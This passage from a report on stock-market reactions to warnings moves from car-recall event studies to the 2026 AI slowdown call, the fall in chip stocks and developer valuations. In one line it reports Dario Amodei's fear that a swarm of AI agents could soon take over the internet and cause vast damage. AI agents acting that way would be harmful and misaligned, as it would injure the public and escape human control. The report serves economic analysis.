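Jarrell and Peltzman also allowed for investors anticipating recalls. The carmakers in their sample averaged two or three major recalls a year between 1967 and 1981, or about one in every ten two-week periods. Jarrell and Peltzman therefore assumed that investors saw a 10% chance of a recall in any two-week period, so the fall in share price reflected only 90% of the recall's cost. Correcting for this made little difference to their results.

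Three years later, Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in a paper also titled *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, reexamined the car recalls and found little evidence of significant losses. Since the earlier result disappeared when other researchers made different choices about the same events, the effect was probably small to begin with.

Bromiley and Marcus found a small effect in their own sample. They started with 147 major recalls by the four large US carmakers in four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983. To exclude recalls that investors had anticipated, they dropped every case in which the *Wall Street Journal* had published a hint of the problem during the previous year. For the remaining 91, the abnormal return over the day of the news and the day before averaged −0.64%. On the sixth and seventh trading days afterwards, the shares gained 1.11%, which more than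 reversed the loss.

Bromiley and Marcus suggested that investors might have overreacted at first, though they warned that the rebound could be an anomaly. Part of the rebound could also have come from a few days on which the whole market rose, because they subtracted each company's own average return instead of using the market model.

They also offered a different explanation of why losses might exceed the direct cost of a recall. Investors expect each carmaker to have a certain number of recalls a year. A new recall costs money and leads investors to expect more recalls in future, so the share price falls for both reasons, even if no customer has lost faith in the brand. If so, share prices should rise gradually while no recalls occur. The carmakers' shares did beat their usual returns by about 4% in the three months before a recall.

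The losses varied widely between periods. They were large enough to distinguish from chance only in 1977–78, when they averaged 0.73% on each of the two days. In those years the US road safety regulator enforced the recall rules so vigorously that carmakers recalled more cars than they produced. Chrysler, which was then close to bankruptcy, lost about 1% a day. Investors seem to have reacted less to the defect than to what the government might do about it and whether the company could survive the expense.

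Few individual recalls had a detectable effect on the share price. Of the 91, only two produced a significant fall over the two days, and three produced a significant rise. About 40% of the two-day returns were positive. A manager who followed the share price after each recall could easily have concluded that investors didn't mind recalls, or even liked them. Bromiley and Marcus mention a financial officer at Ford who gave up on the stock market as a guide to the company's performance. Ford's shares had fallen on the day a court acquitted the company in a trial over the Pinto, a small car with a dangerous fuel tank, and had risen after it announced a quarterly loss and a lower dividend.

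Later work mostly supports the finding that recalls lower a firm's market value on average. Brad Barber and Masako Darrough studied three American and three Japanese carmakers over about 20 years and found notable losses to shareholders, according to UC Davis' *Study Says Japanese Cars Have Better Reliability Than U.S. Cars*. Gao, Xie and colleagues also write that a recall usually makes the share price fall immediately.

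A recall can hurt or help the firm's competitors. In 2007 US regulators issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, many of them because of lead in the paint. Most of the toys came from a few large manufacturers, but sales and share prices fell across that part of the industry, according to *The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls* (2009), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Parents apparently concluded that the problem lay in toys in general. When Firestone recalled tyres it had supplied for the Ford Explorer, however, drivers still needed tyres and could buy another brand. *Market overreaction to product recall revisited* (2004) reports that the main competitors in both the tyre and car industries gained.

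Investors do not always reward a company for acting early. Yubo Chen, Shankar Ganesan and Yong Liu (2009), in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, studied recalls of consumer products in the United States between 1996 and 2007. Companies that recalled a product proactively lost more value than those that responded passively. The researchers suggested that investors take a prompt recall as a sign that the company expects heavy losses. Selection could produce the same pattern, since a company has more reason to hurry if the defect is serious.

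*The Impact of Product Recall Announcements on Stock Market Reaction* found that investors in China reacted worse to passive recalls than to proactive ones, and that recalls cost Chinese companies more than American ones. The evidence is thin, however, because the paper covered only 29 announcements.

Results in the United States may also depend on the period measured. Liu, Shankar and Yun (2017), in *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls*, studied long-term returns as well as those in the first few days for 280 car recalls between 2005 and 2015. Companies did best in the long run if they began the recall voluntarily and helped customers afterwards, according to the Marketing Science Institute's summary, *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*. This resembles Tucker's result for profit warnings, where the penalty for openness faded within months.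 In both cases the early loss is easier to measure than the later recovery.

### Risk factors in annual reports

Since 2005, US regulators have required most listed companies to include a section on risk factors in their annual reports. The effect of this section is hard to measure with an ordinary event study, because a company publishes it together with its accounts and other information, and most of the text is the same as the year before. Researchers have therefore measured how much a company writes about risk and looked at what its shares do when the amount changes.

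In *Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions*, Todd Kravet and Volkan Muslu (2013) counted the sentences about risk in companies' annual reports. When a company's count rose from one year to the next, its share price tended to swing more and investors traded more, both around publication and afterwards. Analysts' forecast revisions also varied more. These links were weaker for changes that set a company apart from the rest of its industry, which supports the complaint that much of what companies write about their risks is boilerplate that could appear in any company's report.

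*The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell et al., 2014) was more favourable about risk disclosures. It found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them and gave more space to the kinds of risk that affected them most. Companies that disclosed more risk had more volatile shares afterwards. Unexpectedly long disclosures were associated with lower share prices, which is consistent with investors coming to see the shares as riskier.

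Neither study proves that the text caused these changes. If a company's business becomes riskier, its lawyers will write more and its share price will swing more, even if no investor reads the report. Counting sentences also gives one about human extinction the same weight as one about exchange rates, so these results can't show how investors would react to the extinction sentence in Anthropic's prospectus.

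### A known defect and a whole technology

These studies suggest what to expect if investors treated an AI warning like any other. News that directly lowers the coming year's profits can reduce a company's value by a tenth or more in a day. News of a safety defect usually reduces it much less, by under 1% in Bromiley and Marcus's sample. Longer lists of risks are associated with more volatile shares and somewhat lower prices. If a developer's warning had the same effect as the average car recall, a test using only that developer's share price would have barely more than a 5% chance of detecting it, and 5% is the test's false alarm rate.

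A recall concerns a defect that engineers can identify and repair, so investors can estimate the cost. Notices, parts and labour for recalling 1.5 million Pintos cost an estimated $33 million to $43 million in 1981 dollars. A developer that warns about AI in general usually doesn't withdraw anything or promise a repair, so investors have no repair cost to estimate. They also have less reason to think the developer has learned something new about its product.

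A defect such as faulty brakes is also plainly bad news about the product and doesn't make it seem better in other ways. The recall studies therefore give some idea of how much market value a developer might lose by issuing a warning, but not how much it might gain by appearing more capable.

Customers who distrust one brand of tyre can buy another, but no AI company benefits if customers come to distrust AI as a whole, so the toy recalls are a closer comparison than the Firestone recall. An industry-wide loss is harder to measure, because AI companies make up a large part of the stock index used as the benchmark. Suppose they account for 30% of the index and a warning lowers all their share prices by 5%. The index then falls by 1.5% even if no other share moves. For an AI company with a b of 1.5, 2.25 percentage points of the fall count as normal under the market model, so the abnormal return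 is about −2.75% instead of −5%.

Recalls have a clear date, but AI developers have repeated much the same warning for years, so any effect on prices may have come long before the warning appeared in a prospectus. A researcher might find a reaction only where a warning contained something new, such as a specific capability outsiders did not know about, and came out on a day with little other news.

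## AI warnings and the share prices of listed companies

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down, and the heads of its main competitors backed him the same day. When the US stock market opened on Monday, chipmakers' shares fell sharply. This is the clearest case so far of share prices moving after a warning from AI developers, though investors also received a lot of other news at the same time.

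### The slowdown call

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that developers must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He added that progress would still seem fast. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. According to the Austrian news agency APA's market report *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026), he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

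Dario Amodei's plan to slow AI development had three steps. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, pointed out that Anthropic committed only to the first, which was to give outside inspectors a desk, an access badge and a laptop in its own building. The other two steps were requests to everyone else. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, all wrote on social media that they agreed. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", according to Brewster (2026) in the article of that title.

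Investors had heard Amodei warn about AI for years, and in June Anthropic had already proposed a conditional pause that few people thought possible. The news was that the competitors whose agreement it would need now said they ​also wanted a slower pace. Unlike the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, which contained no proposal to reduce chip purchases, a slower pace would also cost particular companies money, because a developer that trains new models more slowly may need fewer chips.

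The essay appeared at about 10 a.m. New York time on a Saturday, so investors had nearly two days to read it before they could trade US shares, which makes the reaction easier to date than most. On Sunday, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) reported that market watchers expected shares of chipmakers and their suppliers to fall on Monday, but only briefly.

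The first half of that forecast was right. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies listed in the United States, fell 5.9% on Monday, September 14. The Nasdaq Composite, which contains many technology companies, fell 0.56%, and the broader S&P 500 fell 0.48%, according to TheStreet Pro's *US Equity Markets Bend But Don't Break*. Shares in cybersecurity and other software companies rose strongly, as did those of Alphabet and Meta.

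### How unusual the fall was

Chip shares usually rise and fall more than the market, so suppose the chip index moves 1.5% for every 1% move in the S&P 500 (a beta of 1.5) and is flat on average when the S&P 500 is flat. The S&P 500 fell 0.48% on Monday, so the chip index should have fallen 0.72% (1.5 × 0.48%). It fell 5.86%, so its abnormal return was −5.1%.

The assumed beta makes little difference because the market moved so little. A beta of 1 gives an abnormal return of −5.4%, and a beta of 2 gives −4.9%. The true abnormal fall is slightly larger because the S&P 500 itself contains many chipmakers. If chipmakers made up 15% of the S&P 500 and fell 4% on average, they lowered it by 0.6%, more than its total fall. The other companies would then have risen slightly on average, and almost all of the chip index's fall would be abnormal.

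An abnormal return of −5.1% is statistically significant if the standard deviation of the index's daily abnormal returns was below about 2.6% (5.1/1.96). It would be in a calm year, but chip shares were volatile in 2026. Two market bulletins from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, *费城半导体指数日内跌2%* (2026) and *美股芯片股多数走低 Arm跌近10% 费城半导体指数跌3%* (2026), link to its reports of a 7% fall during trading on July 7 and a 5% fall on July 27. The index was down more than 7% at one point on October 30 (EconoTimes, *Intel Leads Semiconductor Selloff as Philadelphia Index Falls More Than 7%*, 2026) and fell 12.25% on November 5 (EconoTimes, *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%*, 2026).

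Including September 14, the index was down 5% or more at some point on at least five days in about four months. If returns were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.6%, one would expect two or three such days. The comparison is rough because these are total falls, and some shrank before the close. Still, falls this large were too frequent in 2026 for the size of this one alone to show that the slowdown call caused it.

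The better evidence is that market watchers named the shares that would fall before trading began. An explanation found afterwards is weaker evidence, because the newspaper nearly always contains some possible reason for a bad day. Asian shares had also fallen before New York opened, which APA attributed partly to growing demands for AI regulation.

### Who sells and who buys computing power

Most of the companies whose shares fell supply AI data centres, while shares in several companies that pay for those data centres rose. The table shows some of the changes on September 14. The closing figures come from APA and from *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI"减速"吓崩了谁？* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial website 金融界. The figures for Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet are based on morning prices from *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026).

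| Company | What it sells | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Teradyne | Machines that test chips | −13.3% |
| Arm | Chip designs | −9.7% |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | −7.6% |
| Micron | Memory chips | −5.3% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4% |
| Amazon | Cloud computing, retail | −1.6% (morning) |
| Meta | Advertising | +1.4% (morning) |
| Microsoft | Software, cloud computing | +1.6% (morning) |
| Alphabet | Advertising, cloud computing | almost +2% (morning) |
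| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Okta | Cybersecurity | +12% to +14% |

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. If AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google will keep building data centres to meet the demand. If progress slows, they can stop building and collect the income from what they already have. Amazon did something similar when it built fewer warehouses after the pandemic, and its cash flow surged. Nvidia doesn't have that option because its revenue comes from other companies' spending on construction.

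Suppose a cloud company takes in 150 a year after running costs and spends 110 of it on new data centres, leaving 40 for its owners. If it halves that spending, they are left with 95, at least until the existing equipment wears out or becomes outdated.

If the new data centres were going to earn more than they cost, cancelling them should make the company less valuable, even though it saves cash this year. The rise in share prices makes sense if each company was building partly because the others were. A company that cut its spending alone would have lost customers to its rivals, which would explain why it didn't do so earlier. If all of them slow down together, they save the money and keep their customers. On this reading, investors bought Alphabet and Meta shares because they thought such a joint slowdown might happen.

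Dan Ives, another analyst, gave a different reason for Meta to gain. If OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, Meta and other developers with weaker models can use the time to catch up. The warning would then hurt the companies that gave it and help their competitors, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a lobbying tactic. A rise in Meta's shares is consistent with both this explanation and Luria's, so share prices can't be used to tell which is right.

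Shares in Teradyne and other equipment makers fell much further than Nvidia's, which fits the idea that investors feared slower growth rather than a collapse in demand. A chip factory needs new machines mainly when it expands. If growth in chip production slows from 40 units a year to 20, chipmakers still sell more each year, but they need only half as many additional machines.

The prospect of slower AI development explains some of the other losses less well. Every stock in the chip index fell. Skyworks, which mainly makes radio chips for phones, lost 10.3%, and ON Semiconductor, which sells largely to carmakers and factories, lost more than 5%. A slowdown in AI would do little direct harm to either company. Investors may have sold chip shares as a group, or some of the day's fall may have had nothing to do with AI.

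The gains in cybersecurity are the most striking figures in the table. Three companies' shares rose 12% on the same day, which is four times the usual move if these shares typically move about 3% a day. APA attributed the gains to worry about the speed of AI development. A warning that AI agents could soon attack the whole internet is a good reason to expect higher spending on defences. But other software companies also rose that day, and investors had feared that AI would replace many of their products. A slowdown would postpone that threat. The security companies could have gained for both reasons, so one can't attribute the entire rise to demand for protection.

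Chip shares could fall by 5% even if investors thought a slowdown unlikely. If a real slowdown would reduce the value of chip companies by 40%, an abnormal return of −5.1% implies that investors raised its probability by about 13 percentage points (5.1/40). If it would reduce their value by only 20%, the implied increase is about 26 points. Most of the analysts quoted at the time thought a slowdown unlikely. Luria said that the labs had announced no moratorium on training and that "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down". Deutsche Bank found it hard to imagine companies stepping back while their rivals pushed ahead, according to TheStreet Pro. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS did not expect a fundamental slowdown either, but APA reports that he called the debate a significant new risk factor because expectations for chip companies were already very optimistic.

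Charu Chanana of Saxo Bank gave a related explanation for why words alone could have such an effect. Investors had priced AI and chip shares on the assumption that demand would be strong and technical progress relentless, and when expectations are that high, even a possible delay can lead them to sell. If Chanana is right, the same warning would have reduced chipmakers' market value less in a year when their shares were cheaper.

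### Oil, interest rates and the president

An event study of September 14 is hard to interpret because other news could also have moved share prices that day. Roytburg wrote that everything investors dislike was happening at once. The price of Brent crude oil rose above $108 a barrel after the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, stepped up their attacks in the Middle East. The yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5%. Traders put the chance that the US Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday at about 95%, according to TheStreet Pro, and had fully priced in a second rise by December.

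The expected rate rise probably explains little, because investors had already priced in most of it.

The movements during the day also suggest that oil and interest rates were not the main reason for the chip index's fall. News that affected the whole market should have moved chip shares and other shares in the same direction at roughly the same times. By early afternoon the main stock indices had recovered to about where they had started, and they then slipped again before the close. Chip shares barely recovered, with their index down almost 6% late in the morning and 5.9% at the close.

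Higher bond yields are harder to dismiss as an explanation. They reduce the value of distant profits more than that of next year's, so they tend to hurt fast-growing companies most. That can't explain why software companies rose, since their value also depends mainly on future growth. But higher yields also make it more expensive to borrow for data centres. This would hurt chipmakers and "neoclouds" (companies such as CoreWeave that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out) more than Alphabet or Microsoft, which have large incomes of their own. Rising yields would therefore explain part of the same split as the slowdown call, but not the 12% rise in cybersecurity shares.

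President Donald Trump attacked the idea of a slowdown. He wrote on his social network that only China was happy about it and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. If his message led investors to conclude that the government would not enforce a slowdown, it limited the fall in chip shares, and the day's return understates the effect the developers' call would have had on its own.

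The slowdown call was probably the largest cause of the chip index's fall, but the −5.1% figure does not isolate the call's effect. It includes any harm the higher yields did to chip companies in particular, and it excludes any loss that Trump's reply prevented.

### The following weeks

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index seems to have recovered within weeks, which suggests that investors did not permanently lower their estimate of future chip sales. 每日经济新闻 put it at 12,433 during trading on September 23, down 2.02% from the previous day's close, which was therefore about 12,690. On October 15 it fell to its lowest level in nearly a month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026). It must therefore have been below its September 23 level in mid-September and then risen by at least 2% by September 22.

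On September 28, two weeks after the fall, the index was down another 3% during the day, though Nvidia rose 1.7%. It closed at 13,218 on October 6, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). The index probably closed below 12,433 on September 14. If so, it was at most about 13,207 before the slowdown call (12,433/0.9414), and it recovered the entire loss in a little over three weeks.

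The recovery has at least two possible explanations. Investors may have overreacted on September 14 and then corrected themselves, as carmakers' shareholders may have done after the recalls that Bromiley and Marcus studied. Or they may have reacted sensibly both times. Within ten days of the essay, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released two new versions of GPT-6, according to headlines in 每日经济新闻. Investors who had sold chip shares in case the developers stopped would then have had less reason to stay away. Investors should respond this way to non-binding statements when they can see what the speaker does afterward. However, releases are weak evidence of how fast developers are training the next generation, and good news about chip demand could also have raised the price.

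After October 6, the chip index fell for eight trading days in a row, its longest losing streak since 2008, and lost 15.7%. Reuters' *Nasdaq climbs as chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026) cited concern about higher interest rates and the cost of financing AI infrastructure. Between October 6 and October 19, the chip index lost 14.4% while the S&P 500 lost 1.6%. With the same beta of 1.5, the abnormal return is −12%, more than twice that of September 14.

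In late July, before the slowdown call, chip shares had also tumbled around the world while most of the US market rose, according to the Associated Press's *Most of Wall Street rises as oil prices continue to ease* (2026). Concern about how long the AI boom could last therefore moved chip shares repeatedly in 2026, with or without a warning from developers. Amodei's essay may have had a large effect partly because investors were already nervous.

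### The developers had no share price

The companies that gave the warning were mostly not publicly traded, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both still private. The fall in chip shares therefore shows what the warning cost the developers' suppliers, not the developers themselves.

Traders could bet on the future share prices of Anthropic and OpenAI through contracts on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. The prices of these contracts are weak evidence of either company's value. Trading in the contracts was thin, so a single large order could move the price. Traders normally keep a derivative's price close to the share price by buying or selling the shares for a profit when the two diverge, but neither company's shares traded on an exchange.

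Alphabet, Google DeepMind's owner, was the closest thing to a listed developer among the companies that endorsed the call, and its shares rose. But it is also one of the largest buyers of computing power. Alphabet and Amazon both own part of Anthropic, and Amazon's shares fell that morning. Neither share price can therefore show how investors thought the essay affected Anthropic. Sean Johnstone, a market commentator quoted by TheStreet Pro, thought that investors were becoming more pessimistic about AI companies' stock market listings, as well as chips and AI debt, even though nobody had announced a cut in computing.

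### Other warnings, and a product announcement

Nvidia's shares rose about 3% on May 30, 2023, the day the statement on the risk of extinction from AI was published, and the company was briefly worth more than $1 trillion for the first time. The statement did not cause the rise. Six days earlier, Nvidia had forecast far higher sales of AI chips than analysts expected, and its shares had jumped about 24% the next day. After a jump that large, a share price can easily move 3% in either direction while investors work out what the news is worth.

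So one can't conclude that warning of extinction was good for Nvidia. Its share price on that date does set a loose limit on any harm. Enthusiasm about Nvidia's sales would have hidden a 1% loss from the warning, but a 10% loss would have been hard to miss. Investors disregarded the statement, as the theory of cheap talk predicts.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 came with far more evidence, including test results and a list of companies that would get early access. This made it a better warning, but its effect on share prices is harder to study because it carried several kinds of news at once. A model that finds security holes can frighten companies into spending more on protection, but it can also do some of the work that security companies sell. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the companies with early access, so their investors learned on the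 same day that attacks might become more dangerous, that AI could compete with some of the firms' products, and that both firms would be able to use the new model before most others. Their share prices that day can show only the combined effect. The slowdown call in September was simpler because it warned of the danger without offering a new tool.

On December 5, 2026, also a Saturday, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public. Stock exchanges were closed, but cryptocurrencies trade all week, and the news site Bloomingbit reported that the price of Bitcoin fell sharply. Bitcoin relies on cryptography to prove who owns each coin, so its holders had a reason to sell. The fall suggests that traders believe developers'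 warnings about specific assets they own. It does not show whether the announcement made Anthropic or OpenAI more or less valuable.

News about products can move prices more than any of these warnings did. IBM's shares fell 13% in one day in February 2026 after Anthropic described how its Claude Code tool could help companies modernise programs written in COBOL. Banks and governments still run many programs in this decades-old language on IBM's large computers, and IBM earns money from maintaining these systems. Investors could see from Anthropic's description which company might lose business and why, even though it contained no warning about catastrophe.

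In these few cases, share prices reacted when AI news changed what investors expected particular companies to sell. The slowdown call threatened chip orders and the COBOL announcement threatened part of IBM's business, while the extinction statement didn't threaten any particular company's sales. This explanation is only a hypothesis, because there are so few cases and some were chosen because the price moved. It is consistent with the finding that investors in carmakers seem to have cared less about defects than about regulators and repair bills.

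### Bond yields around model releases

A price change on a single date may be a coincidence, so several economists have averaged over many AI events. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US government bonds instead of shares. A government bond pays the same amount whichever AI company does well, but its yield, the buyer's annual return, should still depend on what people expect from AI.

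In the simplest version of the theory, ignoring uncertainty, the interest rate after inflation is

r = δ + p + γg

Here δ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer, and p is the yearly probability of an event after which savings no longer matter. If δ is 1%, γ is 2, g is 1% and p is zero, the interest rate is 3%. If people come to believe that AI has a 0.5% chance of killing everyone each year, they will want to save less, and the interest rate has to rise to 3.5% for them to hold the same bonds. The rate also rises to 3.5% if they instead expect consumption to grow by 1.25% a year.

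Andrews and Farboodi point out that p covers two opposite events, which they call "doom" and "bliss". Doom is human extinction, and bliss is growth so fast that scarcity ends. An extra dollar is useless after either one, so bond prices don't show which one investors expect. By contrast, greater uncertainty about growth lowers the interest rate, because people save more as a precaution.

Andrews and Farboodi collected the dates on which OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek released major models in 2023 and 2024. An earlier version of their paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), lists 18 models, from Google's Bard to DeepSeek V3. For each of the 15 release dates with enough data on both sides, they compared bond yields from 15 trading days before the release to 15 after it. They started before the release because outside experts had already tried some of the models, and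 yields did begin to move in advance.

For most maturities, the median yield fell by more than 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower until the end of the period. Yields on inflation-protected government bonds and company bonds also fell. Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain the falls by comparing the release dates with other sets of dates. The falls were statistically significant, especially for long-term bonds. In their model, the average release lowered the yearly probability of doom or bliss by about 0.208 percentage points, lowered expected growth by 0.208/γ points, or did some of both.

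The fall in yields around model releases is strange if a new model is evidence that AI is becoming more powerful and more dangerous. Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus brought forward some of their dates for future AI abilities around the same releases, so at least some observers were impressed. Investors may have expected impressive AI to be bad for ordinary people's consumption. Or something else may have lowered yields at those times, which Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot rule out.

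The estimated effects also look too large when added together. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, noted that they imply long-term yields 1.5 percentage points lower than without the releases, when the average yield was about 4.25%. If only the probability of doom or bliss had changed, the annual probability would have had to fall by about 3 percentage points. Investors would therefore have had to begin 2023 believing that there was at least a 3% chance of one of these events each year. The size of the effect is also sensitive to the method. The July 2025 version put the fall in probability at 0.132 points per release, and the September 2025 version put it more than 50% higher.

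Björkegren repeated the exercise with 47 models released between late 2022 and 2025. Twenty-four were closed, meaning that the developer keeps the model on its own computers, and 23 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify the model. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release, as before, and rose by about the same amount around the median open release. The change for all 47 together was roughly zero.

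The technology in open and closed models is similar, so it is hard to see why one kind should make extinction seem less likely and the other more likely. Björkegren suggests that investors may expect the profits from open models to spread more widely, or expect companies to borrow to run such models themselves. The difference may also be a coincidence. With 31 trading days around each of 47 releases, the average day in the sample falls within about two of these periods. Björkegren's regression allows for the overlap by assuming that the effects of different releases add up, but the periods leave few days outside them for comparison.

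The theory implies that a warning should raise long-term yields if it convinces investors that the risk of extinction is greater, but none of these papers tests this. The rise in bond yields on September 14 is not evidence that investors took this risk more seriously. Yields on two-year and ten-year government bonds reached their highest closing levels in years, but the rise in oil prices and the expected increase in interest rates are enough to explain this, and a believable slowdown might have lowered yields by reducing both growth and danger.

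### Shared shocks and the price of risk

*Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices* (Campos-Martins, 2024) uses share prices to identify events that affect AI companies. A statistical model predicts the day's return for each of a group of large US companies involved in AI, and how far the share is likely to deviate from that prediction. Dividing the size of the actual deviation by what was typical for that share at the time gives e, and the surprise is e² − 1. If a share typically deviates by 3% and on one day deviates by 12%, e is 4 and the surprise is 15. The method counts an AI shock when many AI shares have large surprises on the same day and other industries don't.

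Campos-Martins found such shocks around acquisitions, new products, new versions of existing ones, and AI regulation and policy. The categories don't include warnings from developers. The method would still suit a day like September 14, because squaring removes the direction of the change. A 12% rise at a security company and a 12% fall at an equipment maker both count as large surprises, whereas in an average return they would cancel out. But the measure can't show whether AI companies gained or lost, and someone still has to look through each day's news and decide what caused the shock.

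In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) asks whether investors demand a higher return for holding shares that are exposed to news about AI's dangers. Shen took 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained both a word for AI and a word for risk. A program sorted the words in these articles into 18 topics, of which Shen judged 14 to be about AI risk. Shen then matched the topics, by similarity of meaning, to the seven kinds of danger in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of harms that researchers have described. Finally, Shen measured the daily amount of news about each kind of danger and how strongly each company's shares responded to unexpected changes in that amount.

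Misinformation was the only category of news reliably linked to later share returns. Shares that did well when there was more misinformation news than expected later earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than shares that did badly at those times, or 6% to 7% a year, after allowing for other known influences on returns. The result held in all 30 versions of one of the main tests.

The label is misleading, though, because the whole category comes from one topic, which peaked mostly when newspapers covered the EU's AI Act, US executive orders and state laws, and technology companies' safety promises. Shen concludes that the measure probably tracks how clear AI policy is, and that investors want higher returns for holding shares that lose value when policy is unclear. This again suggests that share prices depend more on how governments react to danger than on the danger itself.

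Shen's data can't show whether investors care about the danger that developers warn of most. The catalogue has a category for failures of AI systems' safety, but none of the 14 topics matched it, so Shen had no data series to test whether investors priced that risk. The sample included articles about human extinction, one of them about the fears of a "godfather of AI", but the program mixed their words into broader topics.

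None of these studies isolates developers' warnings. Andrews and Farboodi and Björkegren studied releases, Campos-Martins started from large price changes, and Shen combined all of one newspaper's coverage of AI risk, regardless of the source. There seems to be no published event study of developers' warnings. Such a study would need a list of dated warnings, compiled without looking at prices. It would also need separate results for chipmakers, cloud companies and security companies, because an average over all of them would hide a split like the one on September 14. If the chip index's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2.6%, ten warnings on separate days would be enough to detect an average effect of about 1.6% (1.96 × 2.6/√10). Detecting an effect as small as that of a typical car recall would take a few dozen. The list could also include Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier,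 Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for AI legislation and appeared at the end of November, when Anthropic already had its own share price.

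## Private funding rounds and Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic and OpenAI were private companies when they gave most of their warnings, so their valuations from that time come from funding rounds. Those valuations rose enormously, but so did revenue. The warnings could therefore account only for whatever part of the rise revenue doesn't explain.

### Valuations and revenue from 2019 to 2026

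The table gives valuations, including the new money, in billions of dollars, and revenue in billions of dollars a year. Most of the revenue figures are run rates, meaning the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The companies announced some of the figures and newspapers got others from people who knew the terms, so the older ones are approximate.

| Developer and date | Valuation | Revenue | Ratio | A main warning beforehand |
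|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2019 | not published | – | – | Withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse |
| OpenAI, 2021 | 14 | – | – | Kept GPT-3 behind a controlled service |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | 29 | – | – | Altman said the worst case was "lights out for all of us" |
| OpenAI, early 2024 | 86 | 2 | 43 | One-sentence extinction statement |
| OpenAI, October 2024 | 157 | 3.6 | 44 | Rated its o1 model a medium weapons risk |
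| OpenAI, March 2025 | 300 | 6 | 50 | Said its models could almost help novices make biological threats |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 500 | 13 | 38 | Expected its next models to reach a high biological risk |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 852 | 24 | 36 | Expected its next models to reach a high hacking risk |
| Anthropic, May 2023 | 4 | – | – | Essay on catastrophic risks from fast progress |
| Anthropic, early 2024 | 18.4 | 0.087 | 211 | Extinction statement; Senate testimony on biological weapons |
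| Anthropic, March 2025 | 61.5 | 1 | 62 | Urged governments to act within 18 months |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | 183 | 5 | 37 | Added safeguards in case Claude Opus 4 could help weapon makers |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 380 | 14 | 27 | Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 965 | 47 | 21 | Kept Mythos Preview from general release |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 1,500 | 68 | 22 | Slowdown call; prospectus |

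The run rate of $87 million for January 2024 comes from the investment site inter.capital, and the $47 billion for May 2026 comes from Quartz (2026). The last row is four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports as $17.0 billion.

*Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $4.6 billion, a figure taken from the prospectus. Quartz gives $10 billion, which is probably a run rate from around the end of that year. A fast-growing company's run rate can be far above its revenue for the year.

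Investors do not appear to have paid a premium for Anthropic or OpenAI because of their warnings. If they had, each company's ratio of valuation to revenue should have risen after the warnings. Anthropic's ratio fell from each funding round to the next between early 2024 and May 2026, as its valuation rose 52-fold and its revenue 540-fold. OpenAI's ratio rose from 43 in early 2024 to a peak of 50, then fell to 36 by March 2026. Over that period, its valuation rose tenfold and its revenue twelvefold.

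Investors who valued Anthropic at 211 times its revenue in early 2024 expected growth, and the ratio fell as that growth arrived, so the fall doesn't show that the warnings did damage either. If anything, investors expected too little growth, since their $18.4 billion valuation was only 0.4 times the revenue run rate that Anthropic reached a little over two years later.

The ratio would also not show the effect of a warning that increased sales. Ortutay notes that Anthropic tries to attract business customers by stressing how seriously it takes safety. If a bank chooses Claude for that reason, the warnings raise revenue and valuation together and leave the ratio unchanged.

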